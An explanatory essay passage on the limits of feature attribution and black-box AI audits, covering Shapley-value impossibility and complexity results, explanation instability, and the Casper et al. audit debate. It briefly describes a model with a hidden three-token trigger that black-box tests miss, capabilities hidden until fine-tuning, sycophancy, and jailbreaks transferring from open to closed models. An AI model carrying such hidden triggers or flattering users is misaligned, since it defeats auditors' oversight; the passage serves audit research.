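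A hospital that asks which phrase in a note led to a diagnosis code often needs the same answer whatever the model's internal mechanism. The mechanism matters more to someone who wants to know how a model will behave after further training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. A model that has lost a harmful ability and one that still has it but no longer shows it could give the same answers until someone fine-tunes them.

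### Inputs nobody tried

Deleting tokens from a 20-token prompt can produce only about a million subsets, while a 50,000-token vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of up to 20 tokens. Suppose a model behaves normally unless its input contains a certain three-token phrase. If the prompt lacks the phrase, so do all million versions of it, and even exact Shapley values will contain no information about the trigger. Random text is also very unlikely to include the phrase. A random 20-token sequence has 18 places where it could start, so the probability that it appears is at most 18/50,000³, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

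Casper and colleagues conclude that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without additional assumptions. One useful assumption is that the test inputs are a random sample of real use. If n such inputs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 0.03% for 10,000 tests. The same reasoning justifies replacing L*'s equivalence query with sampling. But the bound doesn't protect against someone who knows the trigger and types it in, and it no longer applies if people start using the model differently.

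Queries can cover only some of the possible prompts. This is a problem for claims about the model as a whole, but an explanation of why one prompt produced one output doesn't need to cover other prompts.

### What attribution scores leave out

Even on inputs the user has tried, attribution scores can leave out the answer to a simple question. The classifier from the "not bad" example is shown below with a second one in which the words do not interact.

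| Words kept | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| "bad" | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both classifiers have Shapley values of 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". But deleting "bad" lowers the first classifier's score by 0.30 and raises the second's by 0.05. Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell which will happen, and any rule for guessing from them will be wrong about one of the classifiers.

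*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that this problem is general. The theorems assume that the attribution method is complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, such as its average. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of simpler functions, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

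The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of models, which roughly means that a model's behaviour around one input can change while changes elsewhere keep the scores the same. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, the scores can be useless for questions such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, or whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore. Let a be how often a rule based on the scores is right when the true answer is yes, and b how often it is right when the true answer is no. In the worst case, a + b is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

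Bilodeau and colleagues' result is about worst cases, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most trained models. It doesn't cover LIME, whose scores need not sum to a fixed total. The paper states the result for continuous inputs and says it would extend to sufficiently rich discrete ones.

Testing the behaviour directly avoids this problem. For the two classifiers above, one query without "bad" is enough to answer the question. Such tests fall outside the theorems because they measure the behaviour instead of inferring it from a summary.

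*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees. Counterfactual explanations are not informative about differentiable functions, because a differentiable function can take almost any values between two points where its value is known. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative, but these are often stronger than one might expect. The standard is demanding, since an explanation that correctly identifies the word behind one decision can be useful to the person affected without narrowing down the model much.

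### When exact Shapley values are out of reach

The Shapley formula uses 2ⁿ versions of an input, but for some models there is a shortcut. The most relevant of these is the weighted automaton, which has a matrix A for each token and multiplies the matrices together:

f(w) = αᵀ · A(w_1) · A(w_2) · … · A(w_n) · β

Here α and β are fixed vectors. The one-number state-space model fits this form if A_t and B_t depend only on the current token.

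Suppose each matrix is a single number, with 2 for the first token, 3 for the second and 1 for the token that replaces a missing one. The four versions of the input give 6, 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 12. The product (2 + 1) × (3 + 1) gives the same total without listing the versions. For 20 tokens, 20 additions and 19 multiplications replace evaluating about a million versions. Shapley values weight each version by the number of tokens it keeps, so the calculation needs a separate running total for each possible number of kept tokens, but the work still grows polynomially with length.

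This shortcut fails for a recurrent network with the update

h_t = ReLU(W h_(t−1) + v_t)

where v_t is the vector for the current token and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, while ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, so the network's outputs no longer add up in the convenient way.

The difficulty of the calculation also depends on what replaces the missing tokens. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) covers replacements that are likely given the tokens that remain. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) adds the two simpler kinds. In the table, "polynomial" means that a reasonably fast algorithm exists. "NP-hard" and "coNP-hard" mean that almost certainly none does, and experts generally regard "#P-hard" problems as harder still.

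| Replacement for missing tokens | Weighted automaton | Recurrent network with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reference token at each position | Polynomial | coNP-hard |
| Random tokens, whatever the others are | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Random tokens that are likely given the others | Polynomial if each token depends only on the previous one, #P-hard for hidden Markov models | NP-hard |

A hidden Markov model generates each token from an unseen state that changes from step to step.

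The proof for random replacements uses the rule that Shapley values add up to the total effect. If a network outputs 1 for strings it accepts and 0 for the rest, the values for any string add up to its output minus the share of strings of the same length that the network accepts. For a rejected string, the total is therefore zero only if the network rejects every string of that length. Anyone who could compute exact Shapley values quickly could also quickly check whether the network accepts any string of that length. That question is NP-hard because a network of this kind can encode the closest-string problem, which asks whether some string differs from every string on a list in at most k positions.

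These results assume that the model's complete description is available, so they limit people with full access as much as outsiders. They also concern only exact values in the worst case. Marzouk and colleagues leave approximation to future work, but ordinary sampling can be good enough. If the output always lies between 0 and 1, adding a part changes it by at most 1. Averaging over 10,000 random orders then gives each Shapley value a standard error of at most 0.01, however long the input is. But sampling can't distinguish zero from a minute effect, such as one in a network that accepts one string in a million.

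Other kinds of explanation have the same difficulty. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites proofs that finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a neural network's decision is harder than NP under standard assumptions. Greedy rationalization, which similarly searches for a small set of context words, therefore returns a good set that may not be the smallest.

A user could replace the network with a weighted automaton that imitates it, but the Shapley values would then be exact only for the automaton. Linear recurrent networks don't need such a replacement. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that their exact Shapley values are tractable, and that many processors working in parallel can compute them very quickly. This result doesn't extend to a full Mamba model, which has nonlinear steps between its linear updates.

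### Similar inputs, different explanations

People usually expect an explanation to stay roughly the same when the input hardly changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far this holds:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of scores for input x, and the maximum covers inputs x′ close to x. Suppose moving the input by 0.1 changes two scores from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.7. The scores have moved a distance of 0.57, so L is at least 5.7. No value of L is right for every purpose, so L is mainly useful for comparing methods.

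LIME and SHAP were stable when they explained a linear classifier on a simple artificial dataset, but their scores for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then added slight noise to images of handwritten digits. A convolutional network's predicted probabilities barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and occlusion changed greatly. Gradient-based methods were more stable overall, but their maps looked very different for two nearly identical photographs of a dog, which had predicted probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for the same breed.

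A word can't be changed by 0.1, so for text the measure has to compare separate examples that happen to be similar. The closest evidence for language models is the gSMILE test, where adding one irrelevant token to the end of a prompt often changed which words counted as important.

Some of this instability arises because LIME draws new random versions of the input each time it runs. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this sampling as the main source of LIME's instability, and using more queries reduces its effect. Averaging over a wider area also helps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for a version of LIME designed for continuous inputs, L is at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the spread of the perturbations. Doubling the spread halves this bound, but the explanation then describes a larger region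 around the input.

A stable explanation isn't necessarily correct, since a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on models simple enough to reveal the correct scores, and found that LIME was the least stable but the most accurate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. For debugging, they think it should include whatever influenced the output, even noise. They would require more stability if the aim is to understand the phenomenon the model predicts.

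Explanations can also change when a company retrains its model. When two features nearly always occur together, such as "she" and "actress" in a set of biographies, a model can rely on either one, and which one it uses may differ between training runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, cover all the features and stay the same across models. A customer whose explanation changes after an update therefore can't conclude that either explanation was wrong.

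Someone can also build a model that misleads perturbation-based explainers, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out.

### The dispute over black-box audits

An audit is a structured test of whether a system meets requirements, and its result may determine whether a company can sell the system. Casper and colleagues observed in early 2024 that outside auditors of leading AI systems mostly had only black-box access. They argue that rigorous audits need access to the model's internals and to information about its training data and development.

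"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al., 2024) argues that queries can test only a small share of possible inputs, and that an outsider can't test a model separately from the filters around it. It adds that finding a failure from outside gives little idea of how to fix it. It also describes black-box explanations as unreliable, because they often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision.

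One example from Casper and colleagues is a test for sycophancy, in which a model adapts its answers to please the user. An auditor who can only send queries might compare the answers to users who say they are conservative with the answers to users who say they are liberal. Finding no difference would show only that those questions produced none. With internal access, the auditor could train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal values. If no classifier could do this, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike, although the classifiers may just have been too simple. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is still an open problem.

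They also concede that some black-box methods for finding failures are competitive, particularly with language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. Several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from research on open models and then worked on these closed ones. This partly supports both sides, because the attackers didn't need the internals of the model they were targeting but did need those of a similar model.

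Google defended outside testing in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the more careful argument that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system under audit, and auditors can repeat them easily and use them on any type of model. The paper goes too far when it adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if auditors test the same version that customers use, with similar inputs.

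The two papers are compatible, since a minimum can also be insufficient. They differ mostly in what an audit is meant to prove. One query that produces a discriminatory decision proves, without internal access, that the system can discriminate. Proving that the system never discriminates requires much more, and there Casper and colleagues have the better argument. They also answer the usual objection that access would leak trade secrets. Their main practical proposal is that auditors could run their analyses through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises, without taking a copy of the model.

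Auditors could instead ask the company to explain its system's decisions, but its interests may conflict with theirs. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post about a talk, gives the example of a lender that refuses someone a loan. The lender has little motivation to reveal the real reason, because the applicant could then change just enough to get a different decision. The speaker saw little value in trying to guarantee good explanations in such cases.

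Checking a company's explanations from outside is also difficult. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, analysed auditors or groups of users who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for contradictions. The number of queries needed can be impractically large when inputs have many features, because each explanation may apply only to a small region. For example, if inputs are spread evenly and an explanation holds only while each of 20 features stays within a given half of its range, only about one query in a million can test it.

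Honest explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In experiments reported in *XAudit* (2022), auditors who received explanations along with decisions needed significantly fewer queries on average, although the theoretical worst-case results were pessimistic. The paper leaves audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future research.
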